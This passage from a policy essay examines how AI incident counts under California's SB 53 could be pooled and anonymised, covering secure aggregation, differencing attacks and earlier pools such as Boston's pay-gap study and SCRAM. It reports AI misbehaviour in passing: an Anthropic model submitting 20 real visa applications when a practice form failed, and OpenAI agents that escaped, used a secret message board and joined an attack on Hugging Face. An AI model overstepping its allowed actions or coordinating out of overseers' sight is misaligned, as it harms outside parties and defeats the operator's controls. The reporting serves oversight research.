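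A developer could also leave California's pool without leaving the state, by switching to federal reporting. Under SB 53, Cal OES may accept a suitable federal reporting system as a substitute for its own, and a developer that chose it would no longer have to report to California. Readers who learned which developer had switched could estimate its figures by comparing the totals before and after, though the estimate would have the same errors as when any other contributor leaves.

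The same incident can count in one place and not in another. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026. If the EU published a total, it might therefore include incidents that California had left out. Subtracting California's total from it would leave a mix of incidents that only the EU counted and incidents at companies that only the EU covered, and readers could not separate the two.

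*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a different definition, from voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies issued in October 2026. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator put in place. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. In one case that seems to fit, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. This didn't cause the sort of harm that California's legal definition requires.

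The federal definition is broader here, but it doesn't cover everything California counts. If thieves stole a model's weights and someone was injured as a result, California would count the theft as a critical safety incident. It would not be a federal control incident, because the AI system was the target and not the source of the problem. Suppose the federal total were 30 and California's were two, one of which was a theft of this kind. Subtraction gives 28, but 29 of the federal incidents would be missing from California's total. The difference would be misleading even as a count of the incidents California leaves out, and it would reveal nothing about any one company.

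Definitions can also change from one year to the next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, and its working definition included near misses. In November 2026, the Governor of California put forward recommendations that would expand incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also wants the law's coverage widened to include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

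A wider definition would make the total larger and more informative, but it would also include more incidents that companies had already disclosed. If the total were 12 and readers could match seven of these to public announcements, they might suspect that the other five came from developers that had announced nothing. That suspicion could be wrong, because a company that disclosed one incident might have kept another quiet.

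### Whether the public should know the names

The case for anonymity is that developers will reveal more if they have less to fear from regulators, lawsuits and rivals. Hoefer points out that the more useful a report is for preventing the next incident, the more it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, California's Attorney General announced an investigation. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate reports, so governments can learn about problems without punishing the companies that found them.

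SB 53 makes reporting compulsory, but a developer still has to judge for itself whether a model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it demonstrated a materially greater risk. A developer that fears exposure has a reason to decide that a borderline case doesn't qualify, or to keep its description as short as the law allows.

GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Outsiders rarely see such events, so the system would depend even more on developers' honesty. To encourage early and candid reports, the brief recommends piloting *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed such protection to overcome developers' reluctance to disclose information that might expose them to legal action.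 A safe harbour could reduce the legal risk of a named report, but customers or rivals could still hold the incident against the company.

People who favour naming developers can point to how much the public learned once it knew that OpenAI was responsible for the break-in. Experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, began asking how the models had escaped and how quickly the company had noticed. The later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local also reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May, but the investigators could examine only 18 days in June and July and had agreed not to assess how well the company responded. If the public had seen only an anonymous count of one incident, nobody would have had a reason to ask OpenAI what it knew in May. At the August hearing,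 Bauer-Kahan said that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

GovAI adds that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that their agents had breached. This is good evidence that existing reporting laws miss important events, but weaker evidence against anonymity, because SB 53's threshold would have kept the Hugging Face case out of the yearly report even if the report had named every developer. To improve accountability in other ways, the brief also proposes independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to that agent, and follow-up to make sure companies fix what went wrong and the whole industry learns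 from it. An investigator would need to know which company was involved, but the public might not.

Under SB 53, Cal OES can know which developer filed an incident report and can pass the report to the Governor or a federal agency. The yearly report leaves out the developer's name, so the public has to trust officials to act on what they know.

How much a developer gains from anonymity depends on the type of incident. If a model injures someone, the victim and the police may well know which company made it, and the newspapers probably will too. If a developer discovers that an unreleased model has deceived it, there may be no victim, and nobody outside the company may know. Anonymity hides far more in that case, and the state also depends most on the developer's willingness to report.

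## What does secure aggregation hide, and what does it leave exposed?

A body that collects figures from six developers in the ordinary way learns all six. *Secure aggregation* avoids this by using a cryptographic protocol to compute a sum without showing the separate inputs to whoever computes it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the best-known version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). They designed it for *federated learning* on phones, where each phone trains a shared model on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting changes. Those changes can reveal words that the owner typed, but the central server needs only their average over many phones. The same method can add up incident counts.

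### Masks that cancel

Suppose A, B and C want to add up their 40, 12 and 2 incidents on a server that none of them trusts with the figures. They agree to work *modulo 100*, which means adding or subtracting hundreds until every result lies between 0 and 99. For example, 171 becomes 71 and −47 becomes 53. The modulus, here 100, must be larger than the largest possible total.

Each pair of developers then agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. Say A and B draw 73, A and C draw 58, and B and C draw 91. In each pair, the developer that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

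| Developer | Incidents | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 + 73 + 58 = 171 | 71 |
| B | 12 | 12 − 73 + 91 = 30 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 58 − 91 = −147 | 53 |
| Sum | 54 | | 154, which becomes 54 |

The server adds the three numbers it receives and gets the right total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It can't work out the individual counts from those numbers. If the developers had counted 10, 40 and 4 incidents and drawn the masks 20, 41 and 10, they would have sent the same three numbers. For any three counts that add up to 54, some set of masks would produce these numbers, and every set of masks is equally likely.

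*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest version, in which each pair exchanges random numbers over a private channel. The 2017 protocol instead uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard technique in which each developer publishes one key and keeps another secret. Developers A and B each combine their own secret key with the other's public key, and both get the same number, which the server can't work out from the public keys. They then expand that number into as many masks as they need, such as one for each cell of a table.

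The computing time would be negligible for six companies. In a test with 500 participants, each with a list of 100,000 numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues measured less than a second of computing time per participant.

### When a developer drops out

Suppose C agrees on its masks but never sends its number. The server has 71 and 30, which add up to 1 modulo 100. The true total for A and B is 52, but the server's sum still includes the masks they share with C, 58 and 91, which haven't cancelled. The server could ask A and B for those masks. On a network of phones, though, another participant might drop out before answering, and the server would then need that participant's masks too.

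The protocol prepares for this with *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them are enough to rebuild it, while fewer than t reveal nothing. With t = 2, a straight line shows the idea. To share the number 7, pick a random line that has height 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x, and hand out its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points fix the line and therefore the 7, but a line through only one of them could start anywhere. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint at all.)

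Before sending its count, each developer splits its secret key this way and gives one share to each of the others. If C drops out, the remaining developers send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, recalculates 58 and 91, and subtracts them to get 52.

This creates a new problem if C was merely slow. Suppose C's 53 arrives after the server has recalculated C's masks. The server can add 58 and 91 to it, get 202, and learn that C had 2 incidents. A dishonest server could do the same deliberately by pretending that C had dropped out.

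To prevent this, each developer adds a second mask of its own and splits that mask into shares as well. If C's second mask is 36, it sends 89 instead of 53. At the end, the server can request shares of a developer's key if that developer dropped out, or shares of its second mask if its number arrived. Honest developers never hand over both for the same developer. If C's 89 arrives late, the server can remove 58 and 91 but is left with 38, which still includes the second mask of 36.

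Tolerating dropouts makes sense for phones, but in a small pool it can expose a developer's count. Without C, the total covers only A and B, and either can find the other's exact count by subtracting its own. If C then joins and the developers rerun the protocol, the server has totals of 52 and 54, and the difference is C's count. Companies might do better with a protocol like the one in *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025), where nobody can recover the total unless every participant is present. One missing developer would then delay the statistic for everyone, but a publisher can call six companies to follow up on late submissions.

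A pool could also bring in outsiders. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a design in which separate "decryptors", who contribute no data in that round, help the server unmask the sum. Universities or auditors could do this, so that the developers wouldn't depend on their rivals to finish the calculation.

### How many participants can collude

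The choice of t determines how much cheating the protocol can withstand. Suppose t were 3 in a pool of six. A lying server could tell three developers that B had dropped out and tell the other three that it hadn't, and so collect enough shares of both B's key and B's second mask. If t is 4, the server would need eight answers from six developers. A developer that is secretly helping the server can answer both ways, so each accomplice makes the attack easier. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that honest participants' inputs remain private as long as:

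2t > n + c

Here n is the number of participants and c is the number helping the server. To enforce this against a server that breaks the rules, each participant signs the list of survivors it received and checks the others' signatures before releasing any shares.

With six developers, a t of 4 protects against a server with one accomplice, and a t of 5 protects against a server with three. But the total is only certain to include t − c honest developers, where c is the number of accomplices. With a t of 5 and three accomplices, the total could include only two honest developers, and the attackers would learn their combined figure.

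Each developer also needs to know that the public keys it receives belong to the other developers. Otherwise the server could pose as B, C, D, E and F to A and learn every mask that A used. Phone users have no easy way to check whose keys they have received, but staff from six companies could exchange keys at a meeting.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose B is helping the server. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a program given only B's 12 incidents and the other five developers' combined 44 could generate fake protocol messages that no practical test could tell apart from the real ones. B and the server therefore can't learn anything from the real messages about the other five beyond their combined total. Developers without the server's help learn nothing from the messages, and they learn the total only when the server announces it.

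Secure aggregation hides the individual counts only as long as nobody can break the key agreement. Someone who recorded the messages and found a way to break it years later could recover the counts. Secure aggregation also doesn't hide who took part, because the server has to identify whose masks to remove.

Even with these limits, secure aggregation avoids creating a file of each developer's figure (40, 12, 2, 1, 1 and 0). In an ordinary pool, somebody has that file, and a hacker could steal it, an employee could leak it, or a court could order its owner to hand it over. With secure aggregation, a lawyer who wants A's figure has to get it from A, whose own records are no better protected than before.

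In their 2016 version, Bonawitz and colleagues noted that someone who broke into the server after the key exchange would gain nothing, even if the server had logged every message. But the developers hold shares of one another's secrets, and a court that obtained the server's log and enough of those shares could reconstruct A's count. The developers should therefore delete their keys and shares once they have the total.

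### What the total still reveals

Secure aggregation's guarantee covers the messages, but all the attacks on the invented pool used only published totals. B can still subtract its 12 incidents from 56 and estimate A's figure to within 10 per cent. If G joins and the developers run the protocol once for all seven and once for the original six, the totals of 68 and 59 still reveal that G had 9 incidents.

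This distinction explains why two results that seem to contradict each other are both right. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that its protocol is as secure over many rounds as in one, because each round uses fresh randomness. Yet So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, showed that a server can recover individual inputs by running a secure protocol repeatedly. The proof shows that the server learns nothing beyond each round's total, but the attack uses only those totals. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, point out that proofs of this kind don't help when the desired output itself reveals private data.

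Secure aggregation gives developers one new way to protect themselves. No total can include A's figure unless A sends it, and A learns from the protocol who else is taking part. A can therefore keep a list of past rosters, run the query-matrix test on each proposed roster, and refuse to join if the new total would expose A's figure. The list should include the rosters for unpublished totals too, because the server sees the result of every run. In an ordinary pool, A would have to trust the publisher to make this check.

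### Repeated totals with different rosters

So and colleagues studied federated learning in which the server picks a different group of users each round. One of their examples has three users and three rounds, with rosters {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. If the users are A, B and C, and their figures don't change, the totals are 52, 14 and 42. Then:

A = (52 + 42 − 14) / 2 = 40

The same method gives B's 12 and C's 2. Every round was secure on its own, but the three totals together reveal everything.

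With more users, random selection produces the same result without planning by the server. So and colleagues proved that if the server chooses a fixed number of users at random each round and their inputs stay the same, it can almost certainly recover every input after as many rounds as there are users, provided that each round both includes and leaves out a reasonable share of them. They also tested this on real training, where inputs change slightly. The server chose 8 of 40 users in each of 40 late rounds, when the model had almost stopped changing. The average squared error in the recovered models was only about 0.17 per cent of the models' squared size.

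One defence is to sort users into fixed batches and require each batch to take part as a whole or not at all. For example, the server could sort eight users into the batches {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and pick two batches each round. This leaves 6 possible rosters instead of the 70 ways to choose any four users from eight. Users 1 and 2 are always in the same totals, so no combination of totals can separate their values.

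The researchers measure this protection with a number, T. However an attacker weights and combines the totals, the users' figures must either all cancel out or remain in groups of at least T users, with the same weight for everyone in a group. The researchers also considered a looser definition that only requires the result to include at least T users, but an attacker could then obtain the sum of B's figure and 1,000 times A's, which is almost as good as having A's figure alone.

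They also proved that batches are the only way to meet the stricter definition. If an attacker chooses random weights for the totals, two users will almost certainly get different weights if one ever appeared in a roster without the other. Users with the same weight must therefore always have appeared together, which makes them a batch.

The drawback is that a whole batch must sit out if one of its users is absent. In an experiment with 120 users and up to 12 per round, an image-recognition model reached 64.6 per cent accuracy with random selection and 65.0 per cent with batches of six. Accuracy fell to 55.7 per cent with batches of 12, because there were only 10 batches to choose from and the server often couldn't find one with every user present.

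Batching would have greater drawbacks for a pool of six developers. If each missed one deadline in ten at random, a batch of three would be incomplete about 27 per cent of the time. When the batch of A, B and C was missing, the pool's total would fall from 56 to 2. G couldn't join until two other newcomers were ready to form a batch with it.

Batches also don't protect against insiders or against one developer dominating a total. Suppose the developers form batches of two, {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}. Anyone who combines totals might isolate the 52 incidents at A and B, and B could then subtract its own 12 to learn that A had 40. With batches of three, B could isolate the 54 incidents at A, B and C and conclude that A had at most 42, a tighter limit than the 44 it gets from the full total. Both arrangements are less safe than having all six members always report together as a single batch.

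### Attacks when the roster is secret

Hiding the rosters may not prevent these attacks. An attacker needs the rosters to know which equations to solve, but Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Disaggregation* that a server can sometimes work them out from the totals. The server sees the sum of users' model updates each round but not who contributed. It also knows roughly how often each user took part, such as three times in the first ten rounds, because companies collect such statistics to make sure training doesn't drain people's batteries. The server can also stop updating the shared model, so that users keep sending nearly the same update.

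The attack works because each update is a list of thousands of numbers, so totals are unlikely to match in every entry by coincidence. If the total for round 5 equals the sum of the totals for rounds 3 and 7 in every entry, the people in round 5 were probably those in rounds 3 and 7 together. The researchers used an optimisation program to search for each user's pattern of attendance, keeping only patterns that fitted both the totals and the attendance counts. Once they knew who took part in each round, they could recover the individual updates by solving linear equations.

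In simulations where users' updates stayed the same, the attack recovered every roster for 1,024 users from 2,048 rounds. It failed whenever there were fewer rounds than users. It became much less reliable when the server kept updating the model. With 100 users and 200 rounds, it worked if users trained only briefly before sending their updates, but with longer training it often recovered nothing.

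An attacker could get similar side information about a pool of developers, for instance if a company said it had contributed in three of the past four quarters. But if each developer supplies only one count per quarter, the totals contain too little information for this attack. A total of 54 in one quarter might equal the sum of two other quarters' totals by chance. A detailed table would give the attacker more to match, but an attack on six developers would need at least six quarters of tables in which the figures hardly changed.

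### Attacks that recover only some figures

Later research has found that an attacker doesn't need enough totals to recover everyone's figures. Yang, Luo and Li (2025), in *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering*, studied a method that sorts data from several organisations into groups and releases the sum of each group as the sorting proceeds. Earlier researchers had thought this fairly safe because the sums don't determine all the inputs. Yang and colleagues give a small example with three sums over four values. In the invented pool, it would correspond to totals of 54 for A, B and C, 53 for A, B and D, and 3 for C and D. Nobody can separate A from B, but:

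C = (54 − 53 + 3) / 2 = 2

D must then be 1. The researchers' attack looks for values that the sums determine in this way. It recovered inputs exactly in 43 to 48 per cent of runs on artificial data and in 77 per cent of runs on a collection of face photographs. The query-matrix test would detect such cases because it checks each developer separately.

Other studies consider networks without a central server, in which each participant learns the sum of its neighbours' figures. In simulations by Dekker and colleagues, three colluding participants with 15 neighbours between them recovered at least one neighbour's figure 11 per cent of the time, after an average of 8.8 sums each. Their defence is to arrange the network so that participants' neighbourhoods hardly overlap. This assumes that the attackers have no side information. In a small pool, it would also rule out most useful totals, as would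 the overlap limits that Denning and Schlörer dismissed decades earlier.

In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed that colluding participants in such networks can recover their neighbours' inputs even if the protocol hides the rosters and the weight given to each input. To recover them all, the colluders need at least as many independent sums as unknown inputs. If everyone receives the same sum over the whole network, the colluders effectively have only one independent sum, however many of them there are.

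This is a good reason for a pool to give every developer the same total. Suppose it instead sent each small developer the combined total for two larger ones, for comparison. D might receive the total for A and B, E the total for B and C, and F the total for A and C. None of them could separate its pair alone. If the three shared their totals, they would have So and colleagues' three rosters and could work out the individual figures for A, B and C.

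### Why quarterly counts are harder to recover

Most of these attacks assume that inputs stay the same from round to round, which So and colleagues call the worst case. They note that privacy improves when inputs change because the attacker has more unknowns to find. In federated learning, the assumption can be nearly true late in training, when the model has almost settled. Developers in a pool report every three months, so their incident counts have plenty of time to change.

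Suppose the three rosters appear in three successive quarters. The first total is 52 for A and B. In the second quarter, B has 11 incidents and C has 3, so the total is 14. In the third, A has 37 and C has 2, so the total is 39. An attacker who treats the counts as fixed gets 38.5 for A, 13.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Since incidents are whole numbers, the fractions mean that at least one count changed. The estimate for A is still useful, since A had between 37 and 43 incidents in each quarter, but the attacker couldn't tell from the estimate for C whether C had any incidents. The three totals combine six separate figures, and each further quarter adds more unknowns than totals.

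The worst case still applies to late submissions, overlapping tables and restated totals, because the figures for any one quarter are fixed.

### Checking for dominance without seeing the figures

A publisher that collects figures without secure aggregation can see the two largest contributions, so it can apply the p% rule before it releases anything. With secure aggregation, nobody has those two figures, and once the server has the total, it is too late to decide that it was unsafe to reveal.

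The developers would therefore have to run the check inside the protocol. Cancelling masks only work for addition, so finding the two largest figures requires a more general kind of *secure multi-party computation*, which can calculate any function of private inputs. The developers could use it to check whether the total passes without revealing anything else, and unmask the total only if it does. This takes more computing than addition, but still very little for six numbers.

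The answer itself reveals information, because a developer that knows p can use a pass to lower its upper estimate for the largest contribution. The publisher could keep p secret by entering it as another private input, but the developers would then have to trust the publisher not to choose values of p to learn about their figures. If B learned that the total of 56 passed with p at 10 but failed with p at 15, it could deduce that the largest developer had either 39 or 40 incidents. The developers should therefore allow only one check per total.

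A failed check also reveals to everyone that one or two companies account for most of the incidents, and in some pools the members could guess which ones. Random noise offers a different kind of protection. With *distributed differential privacy*, participants add the noise inside the protocol, so the server never sees the exact sum. *DisAgg* (2026) describes combining this with secure aggregation.

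### False contributions

Secure aggregation also makes it easier for a developer to lie about its figures. If A reported 4 incidents to an ordinary publisher after reporting 40 the quarter before, someone would probably ask why. Under the protocol, the server receives only a random-looking number from A. The total for A, B and C would be 18 instead of 54, and nobody but A would know whether A had lied or incidents had really fallen.

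A developer can even enter a negative number. If the total is computed modulo 100, C could enter 90, which has the same effect as −10. The total would then be 42, which looks plausible. C can add back the 10 to learn that A and B had 52 incidents between them, while A and B are left with a false total.

Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol doesn't check inputs. They expected to notice wildly wrong results and rerun the protocol with other participants, but a pool of six companies can't swap in others. They also thought that a participant that doubled its real values would be hard to detect. The protocol doesn't identify a participant that sends faulty messages to stop the others from getting a total, a problem the researchers left to future work. Tools for checking the server don't catch false inputs, because a server can add them up correctly.

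They suggested *range proofs* as a partial remedy. A range proof is a kind of *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything else about it. Each developer would first make a *commitment* to its count, which hides the count from everyone else and prevents the developer from changing it later. The developer would then prove that the committed count is between, say, 0 and 500, and that it used the same count in its masked message. With six developers, the modulus would need to be above 3,000 so that six counts of 500 couldn't wrap around to a small number.

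In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues judged that even one such proof would require more resources than the rest of their protocol. That was a serious objection for phones sending long lists of numbers, but it matters much less for a company with three months to prepare a single count.

A range proof would stop C from entering −10, but it wouldn't stop A from entering 4 instead of its true 40 if the range included both numbers. Limiting each developer to a range close to its previous figure would catch a sudden drop, but it would also block an honest developer that had an unusually bad quarter. Even a proof that a developer had entered the number in its records wouldn't show that those records were complete, or that the developer counted near-misses the same way as its rivals.

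Someone has to look at a developer's records to check that its submitted count is accurate. An auditor could visit A, count the incidents in its logs and ask A to open the sealed commitment for that quarter. If the numbers didn't match, A couldn't claim that it had submitted something else. The auditor would learn A's count but wouldn't need to see anyone else's, so the pool could still avoid putting all six figures in one place. However, A would have to keep the means to open its commitment, which a court could also ask for. Secure aggregation gives a developer less reason to understate its count, because fewer people could see it, but without audits it also removes most of the risk of being caught.

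## What happened when rival organisations pooled confidential figures?

In two projects, organisations used secure computation to pool figures they wouldn't show one another. Boston employers added up their payrolls to measure pay gaps, and companies working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added up their losses from cyberattacks. No AI developers contributed figures, but both projects had to deal with nervous lawyers, typing mistakes and missing participants, problems that proofs about secure aggregation don't cover.

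### Boston's pay-gap study

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city's mayor and local employers, wanted to measure pay gaps from real payrolls. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues recall in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that no third party would risk receiving raw salary figures. The Council's executive director said it had spent more than a year looking for a confidential method before it met the computer scientists at Boston University.

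Each employer typed its total earnings, divided by gender, ethnicity and job level, into a web page that looked like a spreadsheet. According to *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016), the employer's browser added a random number, or mask, to every figure. The university received the masked figures on its server but never saw the combined totals. The Council received the masks and the sum of the masked figures, and subtracted the masks from that sum to get the totals without seeing any single employer's payroll.

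This worked only if the university and the Council didn't combine the data they held. The researchers argued that neither had a reason to, since both wanted the study to succeed and holding payroll data would expose them to legal risk. Some employers still insisted on non-disclosure agreements, even though the data they handed over looked like random numbers. The researchers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with enforceable penalties would have protected employers better. Rival AI developers could ask for such an agreement too.

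About 40 employers contributed data in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* reports that 110 had signed up by March 2016, so many signatories evidently didn't supply data that year. In 2017 the pool reached 114 companies with 166,705 employees, roughly 16 per cent of Greater Boston's workforce. For every dollar a white man earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was larger than federal statistics had suggested. *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Wojtanik, 2023) reports that by 2023 the gap had narrowed from 30 cents to 21, the first improvement the Council had measured.

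The server released no totals until at least five employers had submitted data. That minimum applied to the whole round, not to each cell of the table. The server couldn't have checked individual cells, because a masked zero looks like any other masked number. If only one employer had any Hispanic women among its executives, the total for that cell would have been that employer's exact figure, and the Council would have seen it. The headline results revealed less to the public because they were rounded ratios, which leave an outsider little to subtract.

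The researchers knew that totals could reveal inputs. They noted that privacy improves as more employers contribute, but left measuring the leakage to future work. With the Boston study in mind, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou calculated in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) how much an average salary reveals about one person's pay, including when someone repeats the calculation on overlapping groups.

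One badly mistyped payroll figure could ruin a total, and nobody could look through the submissions to find it. The web page therefore warned employers about suspicious entries and let them replace figures they had already submitted. Employers made these corrections before the Council calculated the result, so the corrections didn't produce a second total that someone could subtract from the first.

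### A pool of nine

In March 2018 the Boston team ran a much smaller pool for the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce. Nine companies each supplied four figures about their spending and dealings with local minority-owned businesses. The Chamber shared the results with the participants, so each company could subtract its own figures from the totals.

One company's figure was too large for the software, which accepted nothing above 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion. Lapets and colleagues raised the limit to about 1.1 trillion during the session without seeing anyone's submission, but they learned that this company's figure was above 4.3 billion. This did little harm, since anyone could have worked that out from the company's public earnings reports.

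The same thing could happen to AI developers that use range proofs. If the pool accepts only counts up to 500 and a developer has 620 incidents, it has to ask for a higher limit, and everyone who hears the request learns that it had more than 500. A pool can avoid this by setting the limit far above any plausible count.

### Cyberattack losses at MIT

Companies that suffer cyberattacks often keep the details quiet to protect their reputations and to avoid showing competitors how they defend themselves. De Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) introduced SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), a platform for pooling data on these attacks.

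According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, pooled data on 50 security incidents in the first run. The researchers compared the incidents with a list of nearly 200 recommended security measures to see which failures had cost the most. Three kinds of failure had each led to losses of more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, failing to block unauthorised network ports, and managing security logs badly.

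The results could be unlocked only if every company used its own secret key, so a company that changed its mind could have stopped the release. Each company had more control than a Boston employer did, but one absent company could delay everyone, whereas Boston's employers could go offline after submitting their figures.

One of SCRAM's findings exposed every contributor's answer to a question. All the companies reported that they blocked unauthorised ports, so anyone who knew that a company had taken part also knew its answer. The same would happen if AI developers pooled their answers on whether they had found a model deceiving them and the result was "all six".

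Data entry was clumsy. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that staff typed figures into computers with no network connection, and that one company's data was in the wrong format. If a pool recalculates its total without a faulty submission, anyone who sees both totals can subtract one from the other to get the faulty figure, which may be close to the true one.

### Four incidents at three companies

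A later round is much better documented. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues pooled data from 25 large US companies with combined annual revenue of $23 billion. All belonged to one industry's group for sharing security information, which the researchers did not name because the results were sensitive.

Each company rated how fully it had adopted 22 security measures. It also reported every incident that cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, along with the amount lost and up to five measures that had failed. SCRAM used these answers to produce 161 statistics, including averages, totals and counts of companies in different ranges.

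Only four incidents occurred, at three of the 25 companies, and they cost $580,000 in total. The other 22 companies contributed zeros, so the total was as easy to break down as one over three companies.

The researchers themselves used the pooled total to estimate the largest loss, which they needed for a model that lets a company forecast its own risk. They knew from the counts that one company had lost between $5,000 and $50,000 and the other two between $50,000 and $500,000. From the total of $580,000, they subtracted $50,000 for the smallest loss and another $50,000 for the middle one, which left $480,000. They rounded this down to $450,000 because the true amounts were uncertain.

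The $480,000 figure isn't a strict upper limit, since the smallest loss could have been well under $50,000. The published ranges put the largest loss between $265,000 and $500,000. One of the three companies could narrow that range much further using its own figure. If the middle company had lost $200,000, it would know that the other two had lost $380,000 together, so the largest loss was between $330,000 and $375,000.

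The researchers also published the losses by the security measure that had failed.

| Failed measure | Losses |
|---|---|
| Evaluating employees' skills | $325,000 |
| Training employees regularly | $90,000 |
| Testing backups | $75,000 |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 |
| Requiring a second form of identification at login | $15,000 |
| Total | $580,000 |

When a company blamed several measures for one incident, the researchers divided the loss equally among them. So an incident blamed on employee skills and at least one other measure added at least as much to the other rows combined as to the employee skills row. The other four rows total only $255,000, so at least $70,000 of the losses must have come from incidents that a company blamed on employee skills alone. Outsiders can't tell which company this was, but other members of the group might know who had been attacked.

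Participants could calculate the same totals from the averages they received. Across 25 companies, 0.064 incidents per company per year is four incidents in two and a half years. At an average of $145,000 each, those incidents cost $580,000 in total.

Reynolds and colleagues wrote that companies could now contribute data "without the risk of revealing or disclosing" anything sensitive. That fairly describes the encrypted calculation but not its results. Students in the same research group had been studying this weakness. Pence's *Beyond Cryptography* (2022) examined what SCRAM's counts could reveal when few companies contribute. Magrefty's 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, used linear programming to show that the platform's results revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Reynolds was an adviser on both theses.

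The companies had expected a much larger total loss. Several suggested it was low because companies willing to join such a study were unusually careful about security. The companies had prepared their own reports and the researchers couldn't check them individually, so the total might also have been low because some companies had missed or left out incidents.

### Subtracting one round from another

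The overlap between the Boston rounds would not expose any one employer's figures. At least 30 employers joined between the first and second rounds, and at least 40 more between the second and third. Subtracting one round's total from the next would give the newcomers' combined payroll, mixed with a year of pay rises, hiring and departures at the other employers.

Even a single newcomer's figures would have been hard to isolate. If one employer had joined a pool of 113 and pay at the others had risen by 3 per cent, the rise would have added about as much to the total as the payrolls of three average employers. The Council now measures the gaps only every two years, which leaves more time for other changes to obscure a newcomer's figures.

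The pool of nine was more exposed because the Chamber planned to repeat it every six months and add companies over time. If an average-sized tenth company joined and the others' spending rose by 3 per cent, subtracting the old total from the new one would overestimate the newcomer's spending by only about a quarter.

SCRAM's rounds covered different groups, so subtracting one round's totals from another's would reveal nothing about a particular company. The first round covered large companies, and another covered 25 companies in one industry. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) also reports a study of municipalities with 84 participants. The weakness in the 25-company round came from publishing several breakdowns of the same four incidents.

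### Which pool is closest to AI developers?

SCRAM is the better match for a pool of AI developers because it counted harmful events that companies had reason to hide, and a few companies could account for all of them. Its first run covered 50 incidents at seven companies, close to the invented pool's 56 incidents at six developers. Payrolls are a much easier case because every employer has one.

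The 25-company round is closer to what might happen with serious AI incidents. If six developers had incidents at the same rate as those companies, the six together would have one every two or three years. Almost every quarterly total would be zero, and when a total wasn't zero, readers would search the news for the company responsible. Less serious AI incidents could be far more common, so a pool might need separate rules for them.

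The Chamber's pool of nine is the best guide to how a small pool's membership might change over time. Its sponsor also wanted more members, as the Frontier Model Forum does for its exchange. But the Chamber pooled figures on companies' spending with minority-owned businesses, which are less likely to end up in a lawsuit than counts of AI incidents.

Differencing is most dangerous when a pool publishes exact totals every quarter for nearly the same small group of members, and none of these pools did that. SCRAM could also keep its participants' names secret, which would be much harder for a pool of AI developers.

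Neither project had to withstand a determined opponent, either. The Boston researchers assumed that everyone would follow the protocol, and the SCRAM researchers analysed their results to improve a risk model. A plaintiff's lawyer who wanted one developer's count would have more reason to collect old bulletins, question former employees and buy data on how many people use each model.

The companies in these pools also had a common unit, since they reported both payrolls and losses in dollars. SCRAM could tell companies to report any incident that cost more than $5,000. AI developers could copy that rule for incidents that cost money, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to count an incident in which a model deceived its developer and did no damage.

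## Which protections work with only a handful of contributors?

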